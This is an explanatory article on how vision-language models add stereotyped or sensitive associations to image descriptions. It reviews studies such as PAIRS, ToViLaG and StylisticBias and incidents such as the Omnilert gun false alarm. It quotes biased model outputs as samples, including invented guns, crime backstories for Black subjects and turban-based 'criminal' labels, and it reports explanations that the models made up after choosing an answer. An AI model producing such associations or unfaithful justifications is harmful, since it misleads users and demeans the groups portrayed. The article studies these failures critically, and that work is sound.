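# Stereotyped and sensitive associations in AI image descriptions: causes, detection and mitigation

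## How do image description models work, and what counts as a stereotyped or sensitive association?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that relates images to text. Some VLMs score how well an image and a text match. Others write an image description, or caption, which can be one sentence or several paragraphs long. These descriptions sometimes include things the image does not show. Some of these additions follow social stereotypes, and some introduce crime, violence, sex, race, religion, poverty or insults.

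Suppose a model describes a photograph of a person holding a baseball bat. Calling the bat a tennis racket would be a harmless error, but calling it a gun would be a sensitive one, because it turns someone playing a sport into someone dangerous. A score that simply counted described objects missing from the picture would penalise both errors equally, though most readers would not. Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, found a model that added a gun to its descriptions of bat pictures when the person shown was Black.

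### Models that score a match

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known model of the scoring kind. It has an image encoder, which turns an image into a vector of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which does the same for a phrase. Both encoders place their embeddings in the same space, so simple arithmetic can compare an image with a phrase. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

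Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The training task is matching. A batch of N pairs allows N × N ways of putting an image with a text, and only N of those are real. For each image i, the model turns its similarities s to all N texts into probabilities:

p(text j | image i) = exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ)

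Here τ is a learned number that sets how strongly the probabilities concentrate on the closest match. The penalty for each image is −log p for its true text, and a second penalty scores each text against all the images in the same way. Reducing the penalties pulls the N true pairs together and pushes the other N² − N apart. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each image was compared with its true caption and 32,767 others. They had first tried training a model to predict the exact words beside each picture, but dropped that approach because it learned too slowly.

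The matching task does not require the text to describe what is visible in the image. The text beside a wedding photograph may name the city or the couple's religion, and the model can improve at matching by learning any feature of the image that helps identify that text.

To classify a picture with CLIP, a user writes candidate phrases and takes the one with the highest score. Some phrase always scores highest, so a user who offers only "a doctor" and "a nurse" will get one of them, even if the picture contains little evidence for either.

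### Models that write

Image description models add a language model to the image encoder. LLaVA, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, is a simple example of this design.

The image encoder, in LLaVA's case CLIP's, first cuts the picture into small square patches, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and computes a vector for each. Vo (2026), in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, calls these vectors visual tokens. A connecting layer then converts them into the format that the language model uses for words. In LLaVA this layer is a single matrix W, so that H = W · Z, where Z holds the image features and H the converted ones. Finally the language model takes in H together with an instruction such as "describe this image" and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every next token, which may be part of a word). It selects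 one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole description is therefore a product:

p(description | image, instruction) = Π_i p(word i | image, instruction, words before i)

The model's reliance on the "words before i" can introduce stereotypes. Once it has written "a woman in scrubs", its next word depends on that phrase as well as the image, and the language model has learned from a large amount of text what tends to follow such words. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) identifies the vision model, the language model, or the two together as possible sources of harm. A vision model might treat a football as important only when it appears beside a masculine-looking person, and a language model might complete a sentence beginning "A woman" with a stereotype.

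Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first trained only W, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained both W and the language model on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about images. They kept the CLIP encoder frozen throughout, so training could change how the language model used CLIP's features but not the features themselves.

*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) describes an encoder, adapter and language model as the prevalent architecture, and *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) still follows a LLaVA-style recipe with a frozen encoder. Larger models vary the training. Qwen3-VL, described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), has the same three modules, but its developers first train only the connecting layer, then train all three modules together on about a trillion tokens. In such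 a model, later training can alter the encoder too.

### What they learn from

The training text comes from people captioning to order, from the web, and increasingly from other models.

COCO, a standard captioning dataset, has 123,287 Flickr photographs with five captions each. Its makers told crowdworkers to describe the important parts of the scene and leave out what might have happened earlier or later. Conceptual Captions has 3.3 million web images, with captions taken from alt-text, the text a web page attaches to an image for people who cannot see it. An automatic pipeline removed profane and pornographic entries and replaced names with labels such as "actor". No one enforces a standard for alt-text, and Wang and colleagues found that its quality varies widely.

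Instruction data teach a model to answer requests. Liu and colleagues generated LLaVA's instruction data with a text-only version of GPT-4. It received COCO captions and the coordinates of labelled objects, and wrote answers as though it were looking at the image. One published example shows people loading luggage into a car. One of the five human captions adds that they are packing "for a trip", and GPT-4's longer description repeats the trip as a fact about the scene. The captioner's guess is harmless and probably right, but a guess about someone's job or character could enter the training data in the same way.

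### The terms

An *association* is a model's tendency to produce or favour one concept when another is present. Researchers can measure associations in an encoder without any written description. Konavoor and Dandekar (2025), in *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, took phrases about occupations and activities and subtracted each phrase's average cosine similarity to female faces from its average similarity to male faces. A positive result means the phrase is more similar, on average, to the male faces. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, ranked a set of images by how well they matched a search query, then compared how often a feature appeared in the top results with how often it appeared in the whole set. When they searched a collection of faces for "person" using the encoder AIMv2, the share of Asian women was 18.7 percentage points higher in the top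 results than in the collection.

Most associations, such as the one between bats and ball games, are useful, and a model without any could not describe a picture. Two overlapping subsets cause problems.

A *stereotyped association* attributes a role, trait or status to someone because of the social group they appear to belong to. Membership is only apparent because a photograph shows skin tone, clothes and hair, which do not establish a person's identity. The attribute need not be insulting. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) also counts positive and neutral generalisations, such as the "model minority" myth, as stereotyping.

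A *sensitive association* brings crime, violence, sex, race, religion, poverty or insult into a description without support in the image. If a model described bats as guns no matter who held them, the association would be sensitive but not stereotyped. If it did so only when the person holding the bat was Black, the association would be both. Calling a woman in scrubs a nurse because she is a woman is stereotyped but not sensitive in this sense.

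A *spurious correlation* is a pattern in the training data that helps prediction there but is not evidence for the thing predicted. In the textbook example, a classifier learns to tell cows from camels by the background, because most photos show cows on grass and camels in deserts. It then mistakes a cow on sand for a camel. Image description models make similar mistakes. In examples from *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an umbrella leads a model to answer "rainy" under a sunny sky, and ski poles lead it to report that a walking person is skiing.

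In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, meaning that it arose by chance or through some third factor. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed how machine-learning researchers use the term and found that few rely on that definition. In practice, researchers object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a human would not use it, or it does social harm. Some of these objections can apply to a correlation when others do not.

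A *hallucination* is a statement in a description about something that is not in the image. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) distinguishes invented objects, wrong attributes of real objects and wrong relations between objects. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) adds a scene level, which covers relations, events and settings. The gun is a hallucinated object. If a description calls a man with a neutral face "an angry man", the anger is a hallucinated attribute, and automatic checks that look only for objects will miss it.

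*Representational harm* is harm done by how a group is portrayed. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models*, contrast it with allocational harm, the unequal distribution of resources or opportunities. Wang and colleagues work with five types:

- imposing an identity on people who have not chosen it
- presenting the link between looks and social groups as natural
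- stereotyping
- erasing, which means failing to recognise people, attributes or objects associated with a group
- demeaning

Corvi and colleagues distinguish a system's act of describing an image from the harm the description can cause, chiefly the strengthening of a social hierarchy. Many papers blur this distinction. A test that counts words in captions measures only the descriptions, so researchers must infer any harm from the results.

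### Hard cases

Some image descriptions mention race accurately but needlessly. Van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, examined human-written captions for photographs of babies. Annotators mentioned race or ethnicity in 3 of 66 images of Asian babies, 4 of 36 images of Black babies and 5 of 504 images of white babies. The counts are too small for the exact rates to mean much, but the wide gap suggests that annotators treated white as the default. Fraser and Kiritchenko found the same pattern in model-generated text, which often used "Black" or "African-American" for Black subjects but did not use "white" or "Caucasian" for white ones.

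Van Miltenburg classifies this pattern as linguistic bias, a systematic difference in word choice that depends on the social category of the person described. It is not hallucination, because each of these captions may be correct. It also doesn't fit the definition of a stereotyped association, because naming a group attributes no role or trait to its members. The image usually gives some support for "Black", though "African-American" also claims a nationality that skin tone cannot show. The pattern can still cause representational harm by making one group the norm and the others exceptions, but checking captions one at a time cannot reveal it.

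A stereotyped guess about someone's job can be statistically likely. Fraser and Kiritchenko built their job pairs, such as doctor and nurse, from US labour statistics, so each stereotype they tested matches a real majority. Suppose nine in ten women wearing scrubs were nurses and the rest were doctors. A model that called them all nurses would be right nine times in ten, and every error would mislabel a woman who is a doctor.

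Whether the correlation between apparent gender and occupation is spurious depends on the test. It is spurious by the causal test, because changing the person's apparent gender in the photograph would not change her job. It might hold up in new data, at least in countries with similar workforces, but it fails the test of social harm. The definition of a stereotyped association avoids this dispute because it depends on the reason for the guess, regardless of how often such guesses are right. "Nurse" is stereotyped if the model would have written "doctor" for a man in the same scrubs, even when the woman is a nurse.

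Fraser and Kiritchenko argue that a model should tell the user when a picture doesn't contain enough information to answer a question. If the picture contains a real cue, such as an expensive suit in a question about wealth, the model may use it, as long as it gives the same answer for everyone with that cue. People often fail to meet this standard too. Van Miltenburg reproduces a photograph of a bald man with crossed arms facing a blond woman. In four of its five human captions, the writer guessed that the setting was a workplace, and two of those captions describe the woman's boss scolding or criticising her.

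If the person in a photograph is holding a gun, "a person holding a gun" is not a sensitive association. A rule against all mention of weapons would make descriptions worse, and sometimes dangerous. "A criminal holding a gun" is different because the photograph doesn't show a crime. Even if every description is accurate, a model might mention the gun when a Black man holds it and omit it when a white man does. Detecting this requires counterfactual images, which differ in only one feature, such as the person's apparent race.

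### Who relies on descriptions

Captioning researchers mention blind and low-vision users more often than any others. Wang and colleagues call the gap between captioning research and studies of what these users need "worrisome". A reader who cannot see the picture is unlikely to notice when a caption describes a bat as a gun.

Photo search relies on descriptions or encoder scores, so a model's associations affect which pictures come up first and which labels they carry. Lee and colleagues cite the best-known failure of this kind, in which an image-recognition system tagged photographs of Black people as "gorillas". In content moderation, where a platform screens uploads for weapons or sexual material, someone can lose a post or an account because a model wrongly detects a gun.

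Image descriptions are also used to train other models. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team collected image-text pairs from the web and had a specially tuned version of an earlier Qwen model rewrite the captions in more detail. For images of well-known things and places, they replaced sparse alt-text with generated descriptions. More detailed captions make better training data, but any stereotype the older model adds becomes part of the text the newer model is trained to reproduce.

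## What sensitive things do models read into ordinary objects and scenes?

Some pictures allow both an innocent and a criminal reading. A person in a ski mask may be a skier or a mugger, and a person standing by a window outside a house may live there or be planning to break in. Fraser and Kiritchenko included such pictures in their study. If a model gives the criminal reading when the person is Black, and everything else in the picture stays the same, apparent race is influencing the output.

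### The PAIRS experiment

Fraser and Kiritchenko's dataset, PAIRS, contains 200 images covering 50 scenarios: 20 ambiguous jobs, 20 everyday scenes such as cooking or riding a bus, and 10 scenes that might suggest a crime. Each scenario has four images, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. They made the images in 2023 with the image generator Midjourney. For each scenario, they started from one acceptable picture, generated close variations with a different person, and checked the results by eye. Small differences in the backgrounds remained.

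Fraser and Kiritchenko tested four open models from 2023 with the same general design: LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl, InstructBLIP and miniGPT-4. In the first part of the study, they asked each model to choose between two answers, such as "skier" or "mugger", and repeated every question three times per image. For the crime scenes, they scored an innocent answer as 1, a criminal answer as −1, and a refusal or any other reply as 0. They then compared the average scores for Black and white people. They scored the job and status questions in the same way.

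For jobs, all four models chose the male-dominated occupation significantly more often for men than for women. They tended to describe a man wearing a headset as a systems administrator and a woman wearing one as a receptionist, and a man standing in a restaurant as the manager and a woman as a server. For the everyday scenes, the models answered five questions about social status, with mixed results. Three models rated white people higher in status, but the difference was significant only for mPLUG-Owl and InstructBLIP. The answers were most consistent about where people lived, with all four models placing white people in the suburbs rather than the inner city more often than they did Black people.

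On the ten crime scenes, no model showed a significant racial difference.

Fraser and Kiritchenko then let the models write freely about the same ten scenes. One prompt asked for a detailed description, two asked for a story or a backstory, and two told the model to speak as the person shown. The last asked for five keywords describing how Americans see people like the person in the image. With three runs of each prompt, every model wrote 18 texts per image. To find words that set one group apart, they computed a score for each word w:

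s(w) = log₂ [ (f_D / N_D) / (f_other / N_other) ]

Here f_D is the number of times w appears in the texts about one group's image, and N_D is the total number of words in those texts. The other two terms are the same counts for the remaining three images. Fraser and Kiritchenko listed words that occurred at least three times and scored above 0.6, which means they were about one and a half times as frequent as in the other texts.

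| Scene | What the free text contained |
|---|---|
| Orange jumpsuit beside a chain-link fence | Crime or prison words for the Black man in all four models, the white man in three, the Black woman in two, the white woman in none |
| Courtroom | Crime-related words for the Black man in two models and the Black woman in two; none for the white man or woman |
| Standing near a window | "Criminal" for the Black man only, from mPLUG-Owl |
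| Baseball bat | mPLUG-Owl treated all four people as threatening, but only the Black man as a possible gang member |
| Ski mask | mPLUG-Owl treated all four people as suspicious; miniGPT-4 used "criminal" for the white man only |
| The other five scenes | No obvious difference |

All the invented guns came from mPLUG-Owl, whose distinctive words included "handgun" for the Black man with the bat and "gun" for the Black woman in the ski mask. But it also invented a knife for the white woman in the bat scene. Contrary to the expected stereotype, miniGPT-4 had the white man in the ski-mask scene introduce himself as "a criminal in hiding" and did nothing similar for the two Black subjects.

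LLaVA also described a Black male runner as having grown up in a low-income neighbourhood, and a white female runner as having successful parents and a private education. The runners differ in gender as well as race, so this pair alone is weak evidence of racial bias. But when Fraser and Kiritchenko pooled the text from all ten scenes, the words LLaVA used disproportionately for Black subjects included "low-income" and "troubled", and mPLUG-Owl's included "hardship".

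Fraser and Kiritchenko were unsure what an unbiased story would look like. A model that gave all four people the same life would ignore the discrimination that Black people face. But an invented story of hardship has less value than a real person's account, and a model that keeps inventing such stories for Black characters reinforces the stereotype.

### Why the two kinds of prompt disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the scoring. A forced choice can't record whether a model mentions a gun, so a model could call everyone with a bat a "thug" and score the same for Black and white people, even if its longer texts mentioned gangs only for the Black man. Averaging also lets opposite results cancel out, so a model that is harsher on the white man in one scene and on the Black man in another can show no overall gap. And because the comparison combined men with women, it could hide a pattern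 confined to Black men.

Free writing also gives an association more chances to appear. A forced-choice answer takes only a few words, while mPLUG-Owl wrote over 2,000 tokens about each image. Each word affects the ones after it, so a story that mentions an alley early on may include a gang later. This explanation fits how the models work, but the study did not test it.

The two results also rest on different standards of evidence. The forced-choice comparison used a significance test, but with only 60 answers per racial group. If a model chose the criminal reading half the time for both groups, chance alone could easily separate them by up to about 18 percentage points, even if all the answers were independent. Comparing matched pictures makes the test somewhat more sensitive, but three answers about the same picture are hardly independent. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate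 racial difference.

The free-text analysis has the opposite weakness, because four models, ten scenes and four people give 160 word lists, and anyone who searches that many for crime words will find some by chance. One story that used "handgun" three times could put the word on a list. Fraser and Kiritchenko also combined the answers to all six prompts before counting, so the lists do not show whether the gun came from a description or from a story the model had been asked to make up. It would be a plain error about the picture only if it came from a description.

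Single words can also mislead. One of the crime-related words in the courtroom scene is "criminal", which appears on LLaVA's list for the Black woman. That list also contains "defense", "graduate" and "specialize", which suggests that at least some of the text was about a criminal defence lawyer.

PAIRS also has only one picture of each person in each scene. If the Black man's image were slightly darker or his expression slightly harder, that detail could explain a difference that looks racial. PAIRS is good evidence that these 2023 models could produce racially stereotyped crime stories, but weak evidence of how often they did. Estimating a rate takes far more images, which later counterfactual studies have used.

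### Toxic captions for unsafe pictures

*ToViLaG* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2023) reports much higher rates. BLIP-2, the most toxic model tested, wrote at least one toxic caption for 40% of the test images. But all 21,559 images came from categories that the researchers had selected as unsafe, rather than from ordinary photographs. They included 8,595 pornographic pictures, 11,659 pictures meant to represent violence, and 1,305 bloody ones. The violent set probably includes peaceful marches, because it came from a collection of protest photographs and its size matches the number of protest pictures that the researchers list for that collection.

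Each model wrote ten captions per image, and Perspective API, an automatic scorer of offensive text, rated them. The table gives the percentage of images with at least one toxic caption for six of the models.

| Model | Pornographic | Violent or protest | Bloody | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViL | 1.7 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| GIT | 26.7 | 0.3 | 12.4 | 11.6 |
| GRIT | 20.8 | 7.0 | 12.2 | 12.8 |
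| LLaVA | 65.5 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 29.3 |
| BLIP | 77.9 | 1.9 | 7.7 | 32.5 |
| BLIP-2 | 95.0 | 3.8 | 7.8 | 40.4 |

Pornographic pictures make up two-fifths of the set and about 94% of the images that counted against BLIP-2. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on the mix of pictures.

The rates are also higher because an image counts if even one of its ten captions is toxic. If every caption had an independent 5% chance of being toxic, 40% of images would count, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. To address this problem, Wang, Yi and colleagues proposed a second measure, WInToRe, which is roughly the average toxicity of the input images minus the average toxicity of all the captions. On the pornographic pictures it was 0.91 for a model called OFA and 0.31 for BLIP-2. Both models captioned the same images, so BLIP-2's captions must have been about 0.60 more toxic on average, on a scale from 0 to 1,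 and the ten attempts alone don't explain its 95% rate.

A toxic caption can be accurate. Wang, Yi and colleagues mark "naked" as toxic in their printed examples, although the word can accurately describe a pornographic picture. Other captions used obscenities that no accurate description would need. CLIP-ViL scored 1.7% for toxicity on the same pictures, which shows that the pictures did not force toxic wording, though a model can also avoid toxic words by leaving out what a picture shows.

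A sensitive association, by definition, has no support in the image, but ToViLaG mostly measures how models describe images that are already sexual or bloody. Wang, Yi and colleagues concluded that a large portion of users might encounter offensive content, but their test included no ordinary photographs, so it cannot establish this for people who upload them.

### Labels and alarms from other systems

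The best-known public cases involve classifiers, which attach labels or scores to a picture, and detectors, which search an image for one kind of object. These systems do not write descriptions. They can make the same mistakes about objects as a captioning model, but their errors are not direct evidence of how often a captioning model would make them.

**Google's image-labelling service labelled a hand-held thermometer as a gun.** The research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch tested the service on pictures of these thermometers in April 2020. *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* (Kayser-Bril) describes two comparisons. In the first, the service returned "gun" for a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer and "electronic device" for a light-skinned person in a similar photograph, though other differences between the photographs could have changed the label.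 The second comparison used one photograph of a dark-skinned hand. The service returned "gun" for the original and "monocular" for a copy with a salmon-coloured overlay on the hand.

The overlay test is stronger because the object, grip and background stayed the same. Changing the colour of the hand changed the label in that photograph, but this doesn't show that the service generally mistook objects for guns more often in dark hands. An overlay also changes contrast and texture in ways that real skin does not. Neither label was correct, which fits Kayser-Bril's point that most training sets contained very few such thermometers.

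Google apologised and said it had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones, with no evidence of systemic bias. Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher at Delft University of Technology, tried several images and thought the case might be an inaccuracy without a statistical bias, but said only more rigorous testing could settle the question. Within three days the "gun" label had disappeared from the test picture. Google said it had adjusted the confidence scores behind its firearm labels, which can hide a wrong label without changing the association that produced it.

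**"Racy" photographs of women.** The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) examined classifiers from Google, Microsoft and Amazon that help platforms screen uploads for sexual material. Two journalists ran hundreds of photographs of men and women through them. Microsoft's classifier scored two women in underwear 96% for raciness and two men in underwear 14%. Google's rated a photograph of a pregnant belly "very likely" to be racy.

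One picture from the US National Cancer Institute demonstrated a breast examination. Amazon's classifier labelled it "explicit nudity", while Microsoft's was 82% confident that it was explicitly sexual. Amazon's label may be accurate, since a medical photograph can contain nudity, but Microsoft's adds a sexual meaning that the examination doesn't have.

The most informative test used one of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro. Microsoft's classifier scored him below 22% when he was bare-chested and 97% when he put on a bra. When someone held the bra next to him, the score was 99%. So a bra was enough to produce a high score without a woman's body. An association with an object can still disadvantage women, since they usually wear the bras.

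The article gives scores for selected pictures but no error rates for men and women. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said the company's initial results did not suggest a disproportionate rate of false positives for women. Measuring that rate would require agreement on which photographs are racy. Abeba Birhane, who studies large image datasets, told The Guardian that the concept has no single uncontested definition.

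On 20 October 2025, police officers pointed guns at Taki Allen, a Black 16-year-old, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. They handcuffed and searched him, and found a crisp packet. The Baltimore Banner reported that the alarm came from Omnilert, a gun detector that searches frames from the school district's security cameras.

People had several chances to correct the error. Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image first, judged that it showed a gun and forwarded it. Omnilert sent the alert at 7:04 p.m., and the district's security staff had cancelled it by 7:06. The principal missed the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer at 7:17. Armed officers arrived six minutes later.

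Nobody has settled what the detector reacted to. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the packet's colouring and the way Allen held it. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education concluded that the packet had not triggered the alert. Its report, quoted in The Baltimore Banner, instead points to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip or pocket. After seeing the image, Allen said it looked like a bag of chips.

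The inspector general also found that the system "did not show any bias", reasoning that the software looks at moving objects and does not consider race or gender. That reasoning is incomplete, because a detector with no setting for race can still make more errors around dark skin if skin tone affects how it interprets the pixels next to an object. Comparing false-alarm rates for different students would test this, but the reported findings include no such comparison. None of the evidence shows that race caused this alert, either. Allen's grandfather, who believes that bias played a part, also asked whether the principal would have contacted the police about white students. A test of the detector could not answer that question, because it concerns how people responded to the alarm.

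The software looks for objects and does not identify people by their faces (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). Four students sued in November 2026, alleging an unlawful police search, inadequate school procedures and negligence by Omnilert (Lawyers' Committee, *Omnilert Litigation*). They want a court to bar the county from using such detectors until it has proper procedures for checking alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff.

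### Weapon bias in people

At Kenwood, human reviewers reached opposite conclusions about the same alert. Human review is a common safeguard against false alarms, but people have their own racial bias in identifying weapons, which researchers have observed in both civilians and police officers.

Columbia University's *Racial Stereotypes Can Make Us See Weapons Where They Don't Exist* (2025) summarises a study by the psychologist Jon Freeman and two colleagues. Participants sorted pictures of objects into tools and weapons, and each picture was accompanied by a brief view of a Black or white man's face. When the face was Black, they took milliseconds longer to recognise a tool, and sometimes called it a weapon when they answered very quickly.

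The researchers scanned the brains of 31 participants and tested another 422 people online. In the scans, seeing a Black face made the response to a tool in object-processing regions more like the response to a weapon. Participants with larger shifts also had longer delays. These results suggest that the stereotype also affects perception, whereas earlier researchers had largely assumed that people see the object correctly and then fail to control a biased response.

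A vision model that labels a thermometer a gun makes a similar error, but it may not work in a similar way. The evidence about the model is also weaker. Freeman and his colleagues could attribute the delay to the face because they varied it across many trials and hundreds of people, while the overlay test on the thermometer used a single photograph.

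## How do objects, clothes and appearance change what a model says about a person?

A model can link a person with an object or a setting in two ways. It may describe a person as a woman because the image shows a kitchen, or add a kitchen to the description because the image shows a woman. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning*, call the first context-to-gender bias and the second gender-to-context bias. The same distinction applies to race, age and body type.

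### Two directions of inference

Both errors appear in captions from UpDn, an older captioning model. UpDn described a girl on a skateboard as a boy, inferring the person's gender from the context. Skateboards appear mostly with men in COCO, its training set. In another picture, UpDn described a boy's plastic frisbee as a baseball bat, inferring the object from the person.

The same training data can support a stronger association in one direction than in the other. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia report that COCO has about twice as many images of men as of women, and that "kitchen" occurs with words for women about twice as often as with words for men. A model that guessed gender from the kitchen alone would therefore have odds of 2 to 1 in favour of "woman". To get the association in the other direction, divide each count by the number of images of that gender:

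P(kitchen | woman) / P(kitchen | man) ≈ 2 × 2 = 4

A kitchen is roughly four times as common in pictures of women as in pictures of men, even though a person pictured in a kitchen is only twice as likely to be a woman as a man.

*Women also Snowboard* (2018) introduced a training method that makes a captioning model base its gender words on the person rather than the surroundings. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia point out that a model trained this way gets the gender right more often but can choose more stereotyped words for the rest of the caption. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports that models suppress female representations when a picture leaves gender unclear.

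The two directions also need different tests. To measure the effect of context, a researcher keeps the person the same and changes the surroundings. PAIRS did the reverse, changing the person to measure that person's effect. Clothes, hair and make-up fall between person and surroundings, since they are part of someone's appearance but people can change them.

### Clothes, hair and body type

In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of appearance cues one at a time. They generated 500 artificial faces that varied in apparent age, gender, ethnicity and body type, all with a neutral expression and a white background. An image editor then made about 50 versions of each face, each with a single changed feature, such as skin blemishes, hair, beards, make-up, glasses, piercings, tattoos, hats or clothes. This produced about 25,000 images. To save computation,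 the researchers dropped the subtlest and least consistent edits and tested 15,726 images covering 34 cues.

Six open models judged the pictures: LLaVA-v1.6, Qwen3-VL, Pixtral, InternVL3, Gemma-3 and Gemma-4. For each picture they chose between 25 pairs of words, such as wealthy or poor, honest or fraudulent, and competent or incompetent. Every question came in four orderings and three random repeats, which gives 12 answers. The score φ is the share of valid answers that chose the favourable word, and the effect of a cue is the change in that share:

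Δ = φ(edited picture) − φ(original picture)

If a model called someone wealthy in 6 of 12 answers, and in 4 of 12 after the editor put the same person in worn clothes, Δ would be about −0.17. This is close to the actual average for worn clothes across all the models and word pairs. The table gives average shifts for some of the cues.

| Cue | Young faces | Elderly faces |
|---|---|---|
| Worn or distressed clothes | −0.174 | −0.148 |
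| Streetwear | −0.067 | +0.017 |
| Casual clothes | +0.021 | +0.097 |
| Formal or evening wear | +0.083 | +0.171 |
| Messy hair | −0.055 | −0.066 |
| Acne | −0.065 | −0.038 |
| Full beard (men only) | +0.069 | +0.092 |
| Red lipstick (women only) | +0.071 | +0.059 |
| Black hair | +0.003 | −0.002 |

About 15 of the 34 cues account for nearly 80% of the total shift. If all the cues had mattered equally, any 15 would have accounted for 44%, so the effect is concentrated, but less than the paper's subtitle, "A Few Human Visual Cues Drive Most Social Biases in MLLMs", suggests. The percentage also depends on which cues the researchers chose to test, and nine of the 34 are styles of clothing.

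Kolli and colleagues acknowledge that their clothing results combine the effect of the clothes with the effect of the framing, because the clothes need a full-length picture and the original faces are head-and-shoulders portraits. Comparing one outfit with another avoids this problem. On young faces, shabby clothes lowered scores by about 0.20 relative to casual clothes, considerably more than the 0.06 or so that formal wear raised them.

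Compared with casual clothes, formal wear raised scores by almost the same amount for young faces (0.06) and elderly ones (0.07). This also weakens Kolli and colleagues' finding that age amplifies the effect of clothes. They based it on formal wear raising the scores of elderly faces about twice as much as those of young ones, but casual clothes also raised the scores of elderly faces more. A similar finding about body type is better supported, because formal wear added about 0.10 over casual clothes for obese people and about 0.055 for thin people.

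Some cues shifted men's and women's scores in opposite directions. Multiple piercings lowered men's scores by 0.023 and raised women's by 0.011. These shifts are small and nearly cancel out in an overall average.

Kolli and colleagues also compared the unedited faces. For each word pair, they calculated each group's average score and the standard deviation of those averages. Averaged over the models, the standard deviation was 0.075 for age and 0.069 for body type, but only 0.038 for ethnicity and 0.030 for gender. The models tended to rate elderly and obese people less favourably. Most research on social bias in these models concerns race and gender, so it could miss the larger differences by age and body type.

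Some of the measured shift is not bias in the ordinary sense. Scores shifted most between "stylish" and "unstylish", then between "wealthy" and "poor". A model that calls torn clothes unstylish is describing something visible, and clothes are at least weak evidence of wealth. Scores for honesty and loyalty, which clothes give no evidence of, hardly changed. Larger shifts in those traits than in style or wealth would be more worrying. Still, the models had to choose one word every time, so the experiment can't show how often they would comment on a person's wealth unprompted.

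Visual cues such as clothes and objects may affect newer models' judgements less. Gemma-4's judgements of wealth and appearance shifted 42% less than Gemma-3's, and its judgements of personality shifted up to 58% less. The two models also differ in size and design, so the comparison does not identify the cause.

### The face alone

Studies that use ordinary photographs have difficulty separating the effect of a person's face from the effect of everything around it. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by editing only the faces in 48 real photographs of people at work. Each photograph has ten versions, one for each combination of five apparent races and two genders, all with the same clothes, pose and background.

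The face alone changed the answers of current commercial models. When GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and other models had to pick which of two people earned more, they tended to pick men over women and white people over Black people. In most comparisons that included a Black woman, and often in nearly all of them, the models picked the other person. When asked whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching, the models favoured women. Chen and colleagues asked every question twice, swapping the pictures' positions, and discarded the 19% of comparisons in which a model refused or changed its choice. In a separate task, some models recommended different salaries for the same written biography when only the attached face changed.

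Chen and colleagues also asked Gemini the same salary question about photographs from VisBias, an older set of real photographs in which clothes and backgrounds vary freely. They measured how much the answers for each group differed from the answers for everyone. For Black people, the difference was about five times as large on the VisBias photographs as on the edited ones. Clothes and settings could explain much of that gap, but the two collections also show different people. On a question about education, the difference for Black people was instead larger on the edited faces.

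### Do a model's reasons explain its answer?

If a model explained its judgement, a user might see whether it had relied on a stereotype. Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2026) tested this idea in *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models (Student Abstract)*, a small study that first appeared in November 2025. They took 420 adult faces, 30 for each of 14 combinations of race and gender, from FairFace, a collection of cropped face photographs labelled by race, gender and age. They asked five open models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, to choose each person's occupation from a list of 32.

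A cropped face gives almost no evidence of someone's job, but the prompt told the models to choose one from a list that also included "criminal". The models gave "homemaker" and "social worker" more often to women, and "criminal" and "business owner" more often to men. Indian women received "homemaker" and "social worker" more often than women of any other group.

The models' reasons were often inconsistent. One Qwen model cited a smile as evidence that a man was an engineer and that a woman was a homemaker. A LLaVA model labelled a man with dreadlocks a musician, citing his hair and facial expression. The Qwen model labelled a man in a turban a criminal, and its stated reason was that turbans were associated with "certain criminal subcultures or gangs". A larger LLaVA model also cited a turban but answered "homemaker".

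The smile led to different jobs for the man and the woman, so it can't be the whole explanation. Desai and colleagues conclude that the models often generate a justification after selecting an answer, and that features left out of that justification may still influence the answer.

Asking for reasons slightly weakened the bias for some labels, but the same groups still received the same stereotyped jobs. The count for "criminal" fell from 8 to 5, and the peaks for "homemaker" and "business owner" also fell, but the peak for "social worker" rose. Three fewer uses of "criminal" among hundreds of faces and five models could easily be chance.

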